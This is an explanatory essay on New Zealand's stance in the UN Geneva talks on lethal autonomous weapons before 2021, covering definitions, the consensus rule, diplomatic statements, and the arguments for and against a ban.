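# New Zealand's position on lethal autonomous weapons before 2021

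## What were the Geneva talks about, and who set New Zealand's position?

Lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) are weapons that, once activated, select and engage targets without further human intervention. Governments first discussed them at the UN Human Rights Council in May 2013. Dedicated talks under a treaty on conventional weapons opened in Geneva in 2014, and New Zealand attended all eight meetings held by the end of 2019. In *Stopping Killer Robots* (2020), a survey of 97 countries' stated positions, Human Rights Watch counted 30 states that had called for a ban. New Zealand was not one of them. Its ministers changed the country's position on 16 November 2021, when a Cabinet committee agreed that New Zealand would advocate a legally binding instrument, meaning a treaty or protocol that creates new obligations.

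### What counts as an autonomous weapon

No treaty defines the term. The UN's disarmament office (UNODA) acknowledges this in its *Overview of the issue of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2023) and offers only a broad description, close to the one above. New Zealand's Cabinet used much the same wording in *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021), the minute of its November decision. It added that such weapons lie along a spectrum, from existing systems it considered acceptable to future "fully" autonomous ones intended to operate completely outside human control.

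A remotely piloted drone differs from an autonomous weapon, though people often confuse the two. The drone's crew may be on another continent, but a person watches the camera feed, picks the target and releases the missile. With an autonomous weapon, a person decides to switch the system on, and its sensors and software then determine what it hits and when. The same aircraft could be either, depending on how its makers program it.

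A person is "in the loop" when they make each decision to attack, and "on the loop" when the system acts by itself while they supervise and can stop it. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that navies fit to warships as a last defence against incoming missiles, can operate either way. If the gun tracks a missile and then waits for an officer's order to fire, the officer is in the loop. If the crew has set it to engage automatically, the gun fires on anything that fits its threat criteria, and the officer is on the loop, able only to break off the engagement. Navies want the automatic setting because a fast missile leaves a person very little time to decide.

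In reply to an official information request, the New Zealand Defence Force (2025) said that the Phalanx gun was the only autonomous weapon system it employed and had been in service on some navy ships for decades. A ban on everything that selects and engages targets without further intervention would therefore, read literally, have covered a weapon the country already relied on. Few people on any side of the debate wanted that, which is one reason the definition caused so much trouble.

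Digital Watch's *UN GGE on LAWS* (2019) summarises a March 2019 session at which delegations disagreed about how to define these weapons. Some wanted a working definition first. Others replied that the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has worked without a definition of a nuclear weapon, and that narrow technical definitions soon go out of date. They also disagreed about whether a weapon has to be lethal to count. Several described systems that learn from their surroundings and redefine their own task, a much smaller and more futuristic class than one that includes the Phalanx. The International Committee of the Red Cross distinguished weapons whose user chooses the target from weapons that set the exact time and place of an attack based on what they sense around them. It noted that air defence systems already do the latter to a limited extent.

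Many states found it easier to discuss the human role in using these weapons than the machines themselves. "Meaningful human control" is the idea that someone must understand and influence a use of force enough to be responsible for it. The phrase was popular partly because it left so much open that a government could endorse it without committing itself to very much. Human Rights Watch describes Dutch policy as treating control during programming, before the weapon is deployed, as sufficient. Russia argued in November 2019 that "human control" was a matter of subjective assessment and beside the point.

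### The talks and the rule of consensus

The talks took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons. It entered into force in December 1983, and its five protocols contain the specific rules, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *The Convention on Conventional Weapons and Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2014). The Campaign is an international coalition of non-governmental groups that has sought a ban on autonomous weapons since 2013. Supporters of a ban often cited the CCW protocol on blinding laser weapons, which states adopted before those weapons came into general use. Members can add protocols, so a treaty banning autonomous weapons could have taken the form of a new CCW protocol.

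The subject reached the CCW after Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, reported on it in 2013. That November, members agreed to hold an informal meeting of experts. Three such meetings followed, in May 2014, April 2015 and April 2016, with 87, 90 and 94 states attending, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2016). States discussed the subject at these meetings but had no mandate to negotiate.

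In December 2016 the members formalised the talks by creating a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). Any member state could send a delegation, although the name suggests a small panel of specialists. Its task was to explore and agree on possible recommendations. It met for five days in 2017, ten in 2018 and seven in 2019, according to UNODA's *Timeline of LAWS in the CCW*. The pandemic disrupted its 2020 schedule. The group's main product was a set of guiding principles, ten in 2018 and an eleventh in 2019. The principles created no new legal duties. In them, states affirmed, among other things, that humanitarian law applies fully to these weapons and that humans must keep responsibility for decisions to use them.

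A consensus rule did much to limit what the group could produce. The United Nations' *Final report* (2017) of the CCW members' annual meeting required the group to conduct its work and adopt its report by consensus. Carnegie Council's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* contrasts the CCW, where a single objecting state can block a mandate or a decision, with the UN General Assembly, where a majority can carry a resolution over objections. In August 2019 Russia and the United States again opposed proposals to negotiate a treaty, calling the move "premature", and either could have stopped it alone under the consensus rule.

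The Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade (MFAT) wrote in its *Briefing for incoming Minister for Disarmament and Arms Control 2020* (2020) that the CCW had made no progress on important issues in two decades, and that the need for consensus still constrained its work on autonomous weapons. New Zealand's support for a ban therefore could not have produced one at the CCW, but it could have strengthened the case for a treaty there or elsewhere.

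### Four options, and the law already in force

By the session of March 2019 the chair had put four possible outcomes to the delegations, as Digital Watch records:

- A legally binding instrument. Austria, Brazil and Chile had proposed in August 2018 that states negotiate one to ensure meaningful human control over a weapon's "critical functions", essentially the selection and attack of targets. A complete ban would belong here, but so would a treaty that prohibited some systems and regulated others.
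- A political declaration, which is a public commitment without legal force. Luxembourg had recommended one in April 2018, while cautioning that it should be a first step and not an end in itself.
- Guidelines, principles or codes of conduct. These too would not bind anyone, though they could give armed forces more practical direction than a declaration.
- Better implementation of existing legal requirements, including legal reviews of weapons.

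The list had changed slightly since the previous summer. The last of four categories in the United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) was the view that humanitarian law already covered these weapons and no further legal measures were needed. Improving how states apply the law is a more active proposal, although it also leaves the law unchanged. Delegates also accepted that the options were not necessarily mutually exclusive. A government could back a declaration first and a treaty later, so supporting a modest measure did not in itself mean opposing a ban.

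The existing law is mainly international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict. It requires those who plan and carry out attacks, whatever weapon they use, to distinguish civilians from combatants, refrain from attacks likely to cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military advantage, and take precautions to spare civilians.

Weapons reviews take place before a weapon reaches the battlefield. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires parties, when they study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon, to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Each state conducts its own review. At the March 2019 session, one delegation gave the example of 2015 tests of a radar that locates the source of incoming fire so that artillery can shoot back. The radar acquired targets well, but it had difficulty telling types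 of projectile apart and sometimes warned of threats that did not exist. Such testing can expose faults before deployment. Another speaker thought reviews were necessary but insufficient, because commanders would find it increasingly hard to understand such systems and judge whether using them was lawful in a given setting. New Zealand ministers later relied heavily on the claim that existing law already set limits.

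### Who spoke for New Zealand

MFAT was the lead agency. According to its 2020 briefing, four staff in Wellington worked full time on disarmament and non-proliferation policy, covering issues from nuclear weapons to small arms, and three more ran export controls. The country's Permanent Mission in Geneva followed the disarmament bodies there. The disarmament ambassador, Dell Higgie, was the lead negotiator and held the post of ambassador for twelve years from 2009, according to *Dell Higgie*, a profile by the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network (APLN), a regional group working on nuclear disarmament.

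Higgie worked from Wellington. Mary Wareham, a New Zealander who coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, complained in a commentary for Human Rights Watch (2015) that the government had moved the ambassador back to New Zealand and left one diplomat at the Geneva mission to cover disarmament. Wareham was a campaigner criticising the government, but MFAT's staffing figures are broadly consistent with her account. The arrangement ended on 1 February 2021, when Lucy Duncan, the permanent representative in Geneva, also took on the ambassador's role (Inside Government, *Duncan to take disarmament role*).

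Ministers set New Zealand's position on the advice of officials. Since 1987 New Zealand had usually had a separate Minister for Disarmament and Arms Control, a position MFAT believed to be unique in the world. The minister leads on policy and voting positions, including those on "new weapons of concern", so autonomous weapons fell within the job. But nobody held the post for the first four years of the Geneva talks. John Key's National-led government had dropped the portfolio in December 2011, and the only notice was a footnote in the New Zealand Government's *Ministerial List for Announcement on 12 December 2011* (2011) stating that foreign affairs now incorporated its responsibilities. The 1987 nuclear-free law names the disarmament minister as chair of the government's public advisory committee on disarmament, and the campaign group Peace Movement Aotearoa asked in *Minister for Disarmament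 and Arms Control disestablished* (2011) whether the committee could lawfully operate without one.

Labour prime minister Jacinda Ardern announced on 27 February 2018 that the disarmament and arms control portfolio would return, under Winston Peters. In the New Zealand Government's *Action on disarmament and arms control* (2018), she gave largely nuclear reasons, citing the country's anti-nuclear tradition, North Korea, and early ratification of the new nuclear ban treaty, and did not mention autonomous weapons. The appointment took effect on 2 May, according to the New Zealand Gazette's *Appointment of Ministers* (2018).

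| Period | Prime minister | Foreign minister | Disarmament minister |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 to December 2016 | John Key (National) | Murray McCully | None |
| December 2016 to May 2017 | Bill English (National) | Murray McCully | None |
| May to October 2017 | Bill English (National) | Gerry Brownlee | None |
| October 2017 to May 2018 | Jacinda Ardern (Labour) | Winston Peters | None |
| May 2018 to November 2020 | Jacinda Ardern (Labour) | Winston Peters | Winston Peters |
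| From November 2020 | Jacinda Ardern (Labour) | Nanaia Mahuta | Phil Twyford |

Peters led New Zealand First, Labour's coalition partner, and DPMC's *Ministerial List* (2018) shows he was already deputy prime minister and foreign minister. This limited how much the restored disarmament portfolio changed. MFAT told the incoming minister in 2020 that disarmament positions affect relations with other countries, and that the disarmament and foreign ministers would often need to coordinate. Peters held both posts, so he had no other minister to coordinate with. The government even had to make his under-secretary, Fletcher Tabuteau, chair of the advisory committee, because the committee advises the foreign minister. The restored portfolio did not have a separate minister until November 2020, when Twyford took over disarmament and Mahuta took over foreign affairs.

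### The record critics held up against it

New Zealand was already known for its work to ban anti-personnel landmines when it joined these talks. It belonged to the core group of states behind the 1997 treaty, and Parliament passed a law implementing the ban in 1998.

New Zealand played a larger part in the ban on cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area. In 2007 it and six other countries started the Oslo Process, a negotiation outside the CCW. Phil Goff, then disarmament minister, said in the New Zealand Government's *More than 80 countries sign up* (2008) that they had acted out of frustration at the CCW's lack of progress. Officials from 103 countries came to a conference in Wellington in February 2008, and 82 countries signed its declaration. At the final negotiations in Dublin that May, New Zealand played a vital role in winning acceptance of the treaty's definitions,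 according to The Monitor's *New Zealand*, a country profile by researchers who track compliance with the treaty. New Zealand's diplomats therefore had experience of a forum that could not agree and a weapon that was hard to define, the two problems that later hampered the talks on autonomous weapons.

Wareham drew the comparison in 2015, writing that no country with similar disarmament credentials had been as quiet in that year's talks, "except perhaps Belgium". The comparison is fair but imperfect, because landmines and cluster munitions had been injuring civilians for decades when states banned them, and campaigners could point to the victims. The fully autonomous weapons that worried people in Geneva mostly did not exist yet.

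The nuclear case is harder to dismiss because it overlapped with the talks. New Zealand helped convene the 2017 negotiations on the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, signed the treaty that September and ratified it on 31 July 2018, when Peters was both foreign and disarmament minister. No nuclear-armed state supported the treaty, nor did any formal military ally of the United States, including Australia.

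## What did New Zealand say in the talks between 2014 and 2020?

New Zealand was slower and more cautious on autonomous weapons than it had been on nuclear weapons. Its diplomats called human control over the use of force a central question in 2014, said in 2016 that this control must be retained, and told other governments in late 2017 that a response could not be delayed. In August 2020, New Zealand had still not joined the states calling for a ban.

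Harvard Law School's Program on International Law and Armed Conflict (PILAC) has compiled what governments have said about lethal autonomous weapons. Its New Zealand list runs from October 2013 to September 2020 and contains 17 written statements, one recorded speech and one paper written with other states. Nine of the 19 date from the National-led government and ten from the Labour-led one. The list omits some remarks made from the floor, a few of them important.

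### A promised policy and a silent year

New Zealand did not speak in the Human Rights Council debate of May 2013, though almost two dozen states did. That July the foreign minister, Murray McCully, told Peace Movement Aotearoa that the government had no firm policy yet. He agreed that the issue deserved further consideration and promised that New Zealand would take part in international discussions and "develop national policy in this area", according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *New Zealand experts weigh in* (2015).

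New Zealand first spoke internationally about lethal autonomous weapons on 30 October 2013, in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2018) records it as one of 44 states that gave their views for the first time that year. According to Human Rights Watch (2020), New Zealand said governments should work with civil society to find and carry out effective solutions to the challenges of new technologies such as fully autonomous weapons. It did not specify what those solutions should be.

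Joseph Ballard, New Zealand's deputy representative to the Conference on Disarmament, a separate Geneva body, spoke on the opening day of the first CCW meeting, 13 May 2014. The Aotearoa New Zealand Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2014) reported that he wanted delegates to look beyond particular technologies to "the role that we as humans need to play" in decisions to use lethal force. Wareham's 2015 commentary for Human Rights Watch described his statement as a full page of talking points that named human control as a key area for future work, on both legal and ethical grounds. New Zealand also recommended discussing the weapons in other forums, such as the Human Rights Council. This suggestion had some merit, because a human rights body could consider their use in policing and border control, which a treaty on the conduct of war was less suited to address.

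New Zealand said almost nothing at the April 2015 meeting. It described itself as being in "listening mode", according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Wareham said it had not addressed the technology, whether existing law would permit the weapons, their use in law enforcement, the ethics of letting a machine choose a target, a ban, or what the talks should do next. The Harvard list supports the complaint, since it has no New Zealand statement between May 2014 and October 2015.

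Wareham called the silence a failure to deliver on McCully's promise. In August 2015 McCully told the Otago Daily Times that New Zealand would develop its position with other governments once the weapons' likely impact was clearer. This made national policy depend on international talks in which New Zealand mostly listened.

New Zealand's diplomats spoke again later that year. Dell Higgie, the disarmament ambassador, spoke about conventional weapons at the First Committee on 26 October, and Katy Donnelly, who now held Ballard's post, addressed the CCW members' annual meeting on 12 November.

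### April 2016: human control "must be retained"

New Zealand's delegates spoke in at least four sessions of the third informal meeting, according to *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2016). In the session on definitions on 12 April, they gave the country's clearest position so far. Human control over the critical functions of weapons "must be retained", they said, "whether it is understood as meaningful, appropriate or effective". They counted tracking a target as a critical function, along with selecting and engaging it.

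New Zealand's string of adjectives let it commit to the principle without taking a side in the ongoing dispute over how to phrase it. Campaigners and many states spoke of "meaningful human control", while the United States, which saw benefits in more autonomous weapons, preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment". The German chair ended the week with a similar compromise, "appropriate human involvement", which Wareham thought awkward.

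New Zealand also endorsed a Swiss paper that proposed a "compliance-based" approach, and said it was studying the paper's working definition. Switzerland started from the tasks that humanitarian law governs, such as telling a civilian from a combatant. It defined an autonomous weapon as one that could carry out such tasks "in partial or full replacement of a human in the use of force". This definition was wide because it included partial replacement. Britain's was far narrower and covered only a machine able to understand what a commander intends. British delegates also wanted to keep existing highly automated weapons out of the discussion.

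Despite the wide definition, Switzerland thought it premature to adopt a ban, or even to draw a line between acceptable and unacceptable systems. Its approach was also slightly at odds with New Zealand's insistence on human control, because the Swiss paper emphasised tasks instead. If a machine could one day perform the tasks required by law as well as a soldier does, a test of legal compliance might let it act alone, whereas a requirement of human control would not.

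In the session on humanitarian law, New Zealand asked whether states had the technical knowledge to establish that a breach had occurred. The question matters because, if a weapon fails to recognise a civilian, the cause may lie in software that investigators struggle to interpret, and the law does little to deter breaches when nobody can tell what went wrong.

Australia, the Netherlands and Turkey told the same meeting that existing humanitarian law was sufficient. Wareham does not list New Zealand with them, or among the states that spoke for or against a ban. Under their existing policy, the Dutch would not support deploying weapons that lacked meaningful human control, could not support a moratorium, and would review the matter in five years. Three years after McCully's letter, New Zealand had a principle about human control but no comparable policy on the rules that should follow from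 it.

Donnelly spoke for New Zealand twice more that year, on 31 August at the preparatory meeting for the CCW's review conference and on 21 October in the First Committee.

### November 2017: new ministers, similar words

The new formal group nearly failed to meet in its first year. The president of the CCW cancelled the session planned for August 2017 because several members had not paid their dues, with Brazil owing by far the most. On 20 October, in the last days of the National-led government, Donnelly expressed "considerable regret" in the First Committee at the missed meetings. New Zealand hoped the November session would make real progress towards "identifying and addressing the challenges that such systems pose for IHL" (international humanitarian law).

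Labour and New Zealand First had been in office for less than three weeks when the group met on 13 November. New Zealand's opening statement went further than its 2016 position. Acheson (2017), in *Confronting reality*, reported that New Zealand said every use of lethal force required meaningful human control. New Zealand added that such control did not answer every question and that regulating these weapons would take more. It backed a proposal from the UN's disarmament research institute that states agree on which functions humans must control and which technologies put that control in doubt.

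New Zealand also agreed with Austria, Brazil and Pakistan that national weapons reviews were necessary but insufficient. Ray Acheson, who covered the talks for the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, a co-founder of the Campaign, attributed the general doubt about reviews to national bias and a lack of transparency.

New Zealand's statement of 13 November 2017 may be the source of a line that became important later. Human Rights Watch's survey quotes New Zealand's view that "international law already sets limits" on autonomous weapons, and its intention to use existing law to secure meaningful human control. The survey attributes these words to Winston Peters in May 2019, but its footnote links to the 2017 statement. If the footnote is right, New Zealand asked for further regulation and pointed to the limits in existing law on the same day. The two positions are compatible,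 since a law can set some limits and still leave gaps, but the first emphasises the need for new rules and the second emphasises what existing law can do.

New Zealand was more impatient when the group discussed its next steps on 16 November. According to *In pursuit of the unizonk* (Acheson, 2017), New Zealand's delegates said four years of talks had made it clear that a response was needed and must not be delayed. They wanted the group to move on from expert panels to concrete action, and to meet for at least two weeks in 2018. They thought a working definition was a vital starting point.

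They also wanted the group to examine weapons already in use, even if future rules would not cover them, because states needed that information to work out which systems might be unacceptable and why. This position was more open than Britain's in 2016. It also suited New Zealand, which had an automatic gun on its own ships, because it allowed states to study such weapons without threatening to prohibit them.

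That day, thirteen states and the Non-Aligned Movement, which has more than 100 members, called for negotiations on a treaty. Seven other states supported a political declaration. Acheson lists New Zealand in neither group. New Zealand had said that a response was urgent but had not said which one it wanted.

New Zealand's delegates were firmer about the wording of the group's report. When China objected to naming the non-governmental organisations that had attended, New Zealand was among the states that defended the reference. China also wanted to delete a paragraph on how humanitarian law applies to these weapons, then offered a substitute saying that their development and use "should" comply with that law. New Zealand preferred the original paragraph, and its delegates said that "should" had to be changed to "must" if the group adopted China's version.

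The new ministers probably had little influence on this. Donnelly spoke for New Zealand under both governments. The concern with human control and humanitarian law predated the election, and the ministers had less than three weeks to change the policy. The talks had also become more formal, which gave delegates more reason to discuss next steps. New Zealand's participation changed most between April 2015, when it said nothing, and April 2016, when it made detailed statements. McCully was foreign minister throughout that period.

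### Speaking on the options, 2018 and 2019

The Labour-led government had regular chances to take a side as its time in office went on. Going by the agenda items in the Harvard list, Donnelly spoke on human-machine interaction on 11 April 2018 and on the options before the group two days later. New Zealand made statements on the same two subjects on 27 March 2019. It also spoke in the First Committee in October 2018, at the group's session on 20 August 2019, and at the CCW members' annual meetings on 22 November 2018 and 13 November 2019.

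Before the August 2018 session, the national coalition, the Aotearoa New Zealand Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (ANZKRC), complained that New Zealand had "not yet made a statement explicitly calling for a preemptive ban" and remained on the sidelines. The New Zealand news site Scoop published the coalition's release as *Killer robots* (2018). Donnelly had made the statement on the options four months earlier, so New Zealand had evidently addressed the options without choosing a ban.

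In a May 2019 letter to Wareham, Peters, by then disarmament minister, acknowledged legal, ethical and human rights concerns about the weapons. He did not call for a ban or a treaty either, and Human Rights Watch's August 2020 survey records no later New Zealand call for one.

### Who was calling for a ban

The Campaign kept its own running count of states that supported a ban, based on their explicit statements. In April 2016, for example, Chile's representative told the campaigners to "put us on the list". The figures below up to 2017 come from Wareham's dated list, and the last figure comes from Human Rights Watch.

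| Date | States calling for a ban | New since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| May 2014 | 5 | Pakistan, Ecuador, Egypt, Holy See, Cuba |
| April 2015 | 7 | Ghana, Bolivia |
| April 2016 | 14 | Palestine, Zimbabwe, Algeria, Costa Rica, Mexico, Chile, Nicaragua |
| December 2016 | 19 | Panama, Peru, Argentina, Venezuela, Guatemala |
| November 2017 | 22 | Brazil, Iraq, Uganda |
| August 2020 | 30 | Morocco, Jordan, Namibia and others |

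The group still had 22 members in late February 2018, 13 of them Latin American. The Holy See was the only European member. New Zealand's absence looked odd given its disarmament record, but its closest security partners, Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States, were also absent.

The count also understates the demand for new law, because the 30 governments were only those that explicitly sought a ban. Scoop's *Killer robots* (2020), another campaign release, reports that in August 2020 most of the governments that regarded human control as critical wanted a new treaty to preserve it. New Zealand, which had attended every CCW meeting on autonomous weapons, could have asked for binding rules without adopting the campaigners' language. Liechtenstein, which had attended none of the meetings, did so in October 2018 when it told the General Assembly that technical developments clearly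 pointed to a need for new legal obligations.

Luxembourg is perhaps a better comparison, because it changed its position during the talks. It recommended a political declaration in April 2018, and in 2019 it called for a binding instrument that would oblige states to maintain human control. This suggests that small, cautious governments could change position within a year or so.

### The joint commentary of September 2020

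In September 2020 New Zealand, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Chile, Germany, Ireland, Luxembourg and Mexico submitted a joint commentary on four of the group's eleven guiding principles. The four cover humanitarian law, human responsibility, human-machine interaction and accountability. The interaction should keep the weapons' use lawful, and a responsible chain of human command should ensure accountability.

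New Zealand wrote every other item in the Harvard list alone, so writing with other countries was new. Campaigners had described it as standing on the sidelines, but it was now drafting text with some of the most active supporters of new law. Of its partners, Brazil, Chile and Mexico had called for a ban, Austria had joined Brazil and Chile in proposing treaty negotiations in 2018, and Luxembourg now wanted binding rules.

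The list of names reveals little more about New Zealand's position. Germany and Belgium had favoured a political declaration in 2017, and Germany had called a treaty premature. New Zealand, like Germany, could put its name beside Brazil's without accepting Brazil's view of a ban. The subject also carried little political risk, because the whole group, including Russia and the United States, had already adopted the principles by consensus. The commentary brought New Zealand closer to the states that wanted new rules, but it did not commit the government to seeking them, which ministers decided to do 14 months later.

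## Why did ministers and officials not back a ban, and do their reasons hold up?

New Zealand's ministers gave their reasons in a press statement, a few letters and their officials' evidence to MPs. Most of these reasons justified being careful about how a ban was worded, but they were weaker as reasons for taking no side on a treaty. Cabinet had worked around most of them by the end of 2021.

### Too early to take a position

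In August 2015 the Otago Daily Times asked the foreign minister, Murray McCully, about autonomous weapons. His office replied in the name of a spokesman, and Munro printed the answer in *Machine Gunners*. The spokesman said that the technology did not exist yet, and that New Zealand would work out its position with other governments once they knew better where to draw the line between automated and autonomous weapons.

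The worry about where to draw the line was reasonable, because a badly worded ban could have caught the navy's Phalanx guns while missing weapons that nobody had designed yet. Four years later, the defence minister, Ron Mark, was still asking what counted as an autonomous killing device, and thought that some were already on sale in New Zealand for killing pests, according to RNZ's *MPs urged to take strong stance on killer robots* (2019).

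More than 1,000 AI and robotics researchers published an open letter a few weeks before McCully's office replied. Their example was armed quadcopters that search for and kill people who meet set criteria, and they thought such weapons were feasible "within years, not decades". They agreed with the spokesman that the weapons were still to come, but saw this as the reason to act. Mexico reasoned the same way in April 2016, when it called its proposed ban preventive "since the weapons still do not exist", as Human Rights Watch records. By the time a weapon's impact is clear, armed forces have usually paid for it and want to keep it.

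Mary Wareham, the campaign's coordinator, made a related point for Human Rights Watch (2019) after the Christchurch mosque shootings. New Zealand had just banned semi-automatic firearms, 22 years after an official review recommended changes to the gun laws. The comparison is loose, because people in 1997 already knew what a semi-automatic rifle was, but it does show that waiting can do harm.

New Zealand did not stick to the spokesman's conditions. Eight months later its diplomats told the Geneva talks that humans must retain control over critical functions, although governments still had no agreed line. In November 2021 the disarmament minister, Phil Twyford, still believed that nobody was yet deploying fully autonomous weapons on the battlefield, Inside Government reported, but he announced that New Zealand would seek new law. Cabinet ministers had not insisted on a single line, and accepted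 that weapons at different points on the spectrum of autonomy might need different controls. McCully could have taken that approach in 2015, since it did not depend on any later technology.

### Existing law already sets limits

Winston Peters, as disarmament minister, made a different argument in 2019, writing that "our view is that international law already sets limits" on these weapons. He wrote that New Zealand would concentrate on using that law to keep the weapons under meaningful human control.

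Campaigners disagree about where this wording first appeared. Peace Movement Aotearoa, which coordinates the national coalition, traces it to Peters's reply to the coalition on 16 April 2019. Human Rights Watch cites the November 2017 statement, which would put it earlier, but its footnote also labels that statement as a speech to a different UN body in October 2017, so it is weak evidence. Peters most likely used the phrase first in the April letter, though officials may have taken it from an older text. If the letter came first, the government's emphasis had shifted since 2017, when its diplomats wanted further regulation.

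MFAT officials went further than Peters on 2 May 2019, the day after the letter to Wareham. RNZ reported that they told MPs on the Foreign Affairs, Defence and Trade Committee that international law already implicitly banned these weapons, and that the ministry was pushing to make the ban explicit. Yet according to Wareham, New Zealand had said at the Geneva session in late March that states could develop and use such weapons as long as the weapons passed a legal review and their users obeyed the law.

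The claims that autonomous weapons are implicitly banned and that they could be acceptable after a legal review are consistent only if they concern different weapons. A machine that picks its own targets with no effective human control might be unlawful in every case, while a more limited system might pass. The Dutch government said roughly this in April 2018. According to Human Rights Watch, it considered weapons that can change their own goals to be outside meaningful human control and "therefore prohibited under international law". It also rejected a ban treaty as "inexpedient and unfeasible". New Zealand's officials may have had a similar distinction in mind, but neither RNZ nor Wareham reports them drawing it.

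Whether the law contains an implicit ban is disputed. The best argument for one comes from the International Committee of the Red Cross. *Human control for human rights* (Acheson, 2018) reported its view that humanitarian law requires the people who plan, decide on and carry out attacks to make certain judgments. If a weapon leaves nobody in a position to make them, nobody can use it lawfully. Israel, however, thought future autonomous weapons might follow the law better than human soldiers do. A government that agrees with Israel can review its own weapon, find no implicit ban and deploy it.

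A treaty could fill this gap by settling the interpretation, so that the answer no longer depended on who conducted the review. It could also prohibit developing and owning weapons, whereas most of the law of armed conflict governs their use. New Zealand had already accepted this reasoning for landmines. The law prohibited indiscriminate attacks long before 1997, but New Zealand still wanted a treaty that banned making, stockpiling and selling anti-personnel mines. Some campaigners and states also objected on principle to a machine deciding to kill a person, and that objection would remain even if a weapon met every legal test about civilian harm.

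Peters's argument had strengths. Existing humanitarian law already applied to Russia and the United States, which were unlikely to join a new treaty, and using it did not require anyone's consent in Geneva. Demanding new law also carries a risk, because opponents can take the demand as an admission that existing law permits the weapon. In March 2019, Portugal similarly suggested that states concentrate on how existing law applies.

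The Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade (MFAT) later took the opposite view. In its *New Zealand submission to the UN Secretary General on autonomous weapon systems*, which followed a 2023 General Assembly resolution, officials warned that a lack of clarity and the pace of technology raised the risk of unlawful use. They called multilaterally agreed rules and limits the "most robust" response. The 2021 Cabinet decision had already committed New Zealand to pursue an "express prohibition" on systems too unpredictable or uncontrollable to meet legal or ethical requirements, which is close to what officials told MPs they wanted in 2019. The claim that existing law already bans these weapons was therefore quite a good argument for a treaty, although Peters had used a version of it as a reason not to seek one.

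### Getting enough countries on board

MFAT did not want to push too hard for a ban yet because it wanted as many countries as possible to take part, according to Newshub's *Winston Peters called upon to lead war against killer robots* (2019). RNZ, covering the same day's events, reported that the ministry was pushing for an explicit ban. The two accounts are compatible if officials wanted a ban eventually but were in no hurry to get one.

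A further argument, which officials did not make in these reports, is that the countries most able to build autonomous weapons would stay out of a ban, so a political declaration that they might sign would do more good. The US position in August 2018 gives some support to this. Acheson reported that US delegates argued that states should not "stigmatise new technologies" or set new international standards, and should work for responsible use instead. A treaty without the United States, Russia or China would mainly bind countries that had no plans to build the weapons.

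New Zealand had not accepted this reasoning before. It helped to create the landmine and cluster munition treaties, although the United States, Russia and China stayed outside both. Supporters expected the treaties to stigmatise the weapons and so influence even governments that did not join. Many countries stopped making anti-personnel mines, and the legal trade in them all but ended. But Russia has used both mines and cluster munitions heavily in Ukraine, and the United States sent cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023. A treaty without the military powers seems to make a weapon rarer and more embarrassing to use, but not to stop those powers from using or supplying it in a major war.

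The New Zealand academics Michael Winikoff, Stephen Cranefield and Alistair Knott preferred the example of chemical weapons. They argued in Victoria University of Wellington's *Time to take LAWS into our own hands* (2019) that banning these weapons had made their use rare and prevented an arms race. But the United States, Russia and China all joined the chemical weapons treaty, which also has an inspection system, so the example is evidence for the value of wide membership and helps MFAT's case more than theirs.

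The use of autonomous weapons is also harder to prove than the use of mines. Investigators can identify a mine by digging it up, but an autonomous drone may look identical to a remotely piloted one and may differ only in a software setting. Without easy proof, it is harder to shame a government for using a banned weapon.

These are good reasons to want the military powers involved, but they do not require a choice between a declaration and a treaty. Luxembourg had treated a declaration as a first step in 2018. In early 2024, New Zealand endorsed a US-led declaration on the military use of AI while still seeking binding prohibitions, according to the New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *Autonomous Weapon Systems*. It could likewise have backed treaty negotiations in 2019 and still worked on a declaration. Wareham reports that it had not even commented on the proposal from Austria,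 Brazil and Chile to negotiate a treaty.

### A person who can switch it off

New Zealand's diplomats also argued that a person supervising a weapon could provide enough control. AI researchers in New Zealand disputed this in a letter to Peters in March 2019 and sent a copy to Juliet Gerrard, the prime minister's chief science adviser. *LAWS = Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2019), a blog post of 6 March by one of the signatories, reproduces the letter. Winikoff, Cranefield and Knott also signed it, along with nearly 60 others.

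The researchers asked the government to take a clear stand against "weaponizing AI". They wrote that weapons that decide on targets and lethal force without meaningful human control cross a moral line and would allow war at a speed that people could not survive. They quoted New Zealand's delegation as saying that "meaningful human control could be ensured through a human on the loop". The delegation had described two safeguards: programmed constraints on how the weapon selects and engages targets, and "an ability to disengage the system if required".

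As technical experts, the researchers were sceptical. They said fighting often moves too fast for an "abort" button to give a person meaningful control, and that research on how people work with machines shows they struggle to monitor autonomous systems adequately over time. They added that programmed constraints do not change this. They asked New Zealand to announce its support for a ban at the Geneva session later that month and to work towards a treaty, and cited the country's record on nuclear weapons and cluster munitions.

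They did not date the sentence they quoted. According to Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2018 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2018), New Zealand spoke about human control on 11 April 2018 and again on 28 August. The quotation more likely comes from the April statement, because Harvard's compilation has a written text for that date but none for August.

The delegation's argument is easiest to defend for the Phalanx gun, because waiting for an officer to approve each shot could mean losing the ship. People control the gun mostly beforehand, by deciding what it may treat as a threat and when to switch it to automatic. If it can only fire at fast objects heading for the ship in open sea, there is little else it could hit.

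Sean Welsh, a philosopher at the University of Canterbury, showed how a treaty could use this idea by drafting two versions of a possible CCW protocol (Welsh 2019). The first required a human decision between selecting a target and attacking it, which was how Welsh interpreted the campaigners' demand. The second, based on the Dutch idea of meaningful human control, placed the human in a "wider loop" that included defining the classes of target. New Zealand's programmed constraints are closer to the second draft. Because both drafts are treaty text, a government that considered a human on the loop sufficient could still have asked for a treaty that required one.

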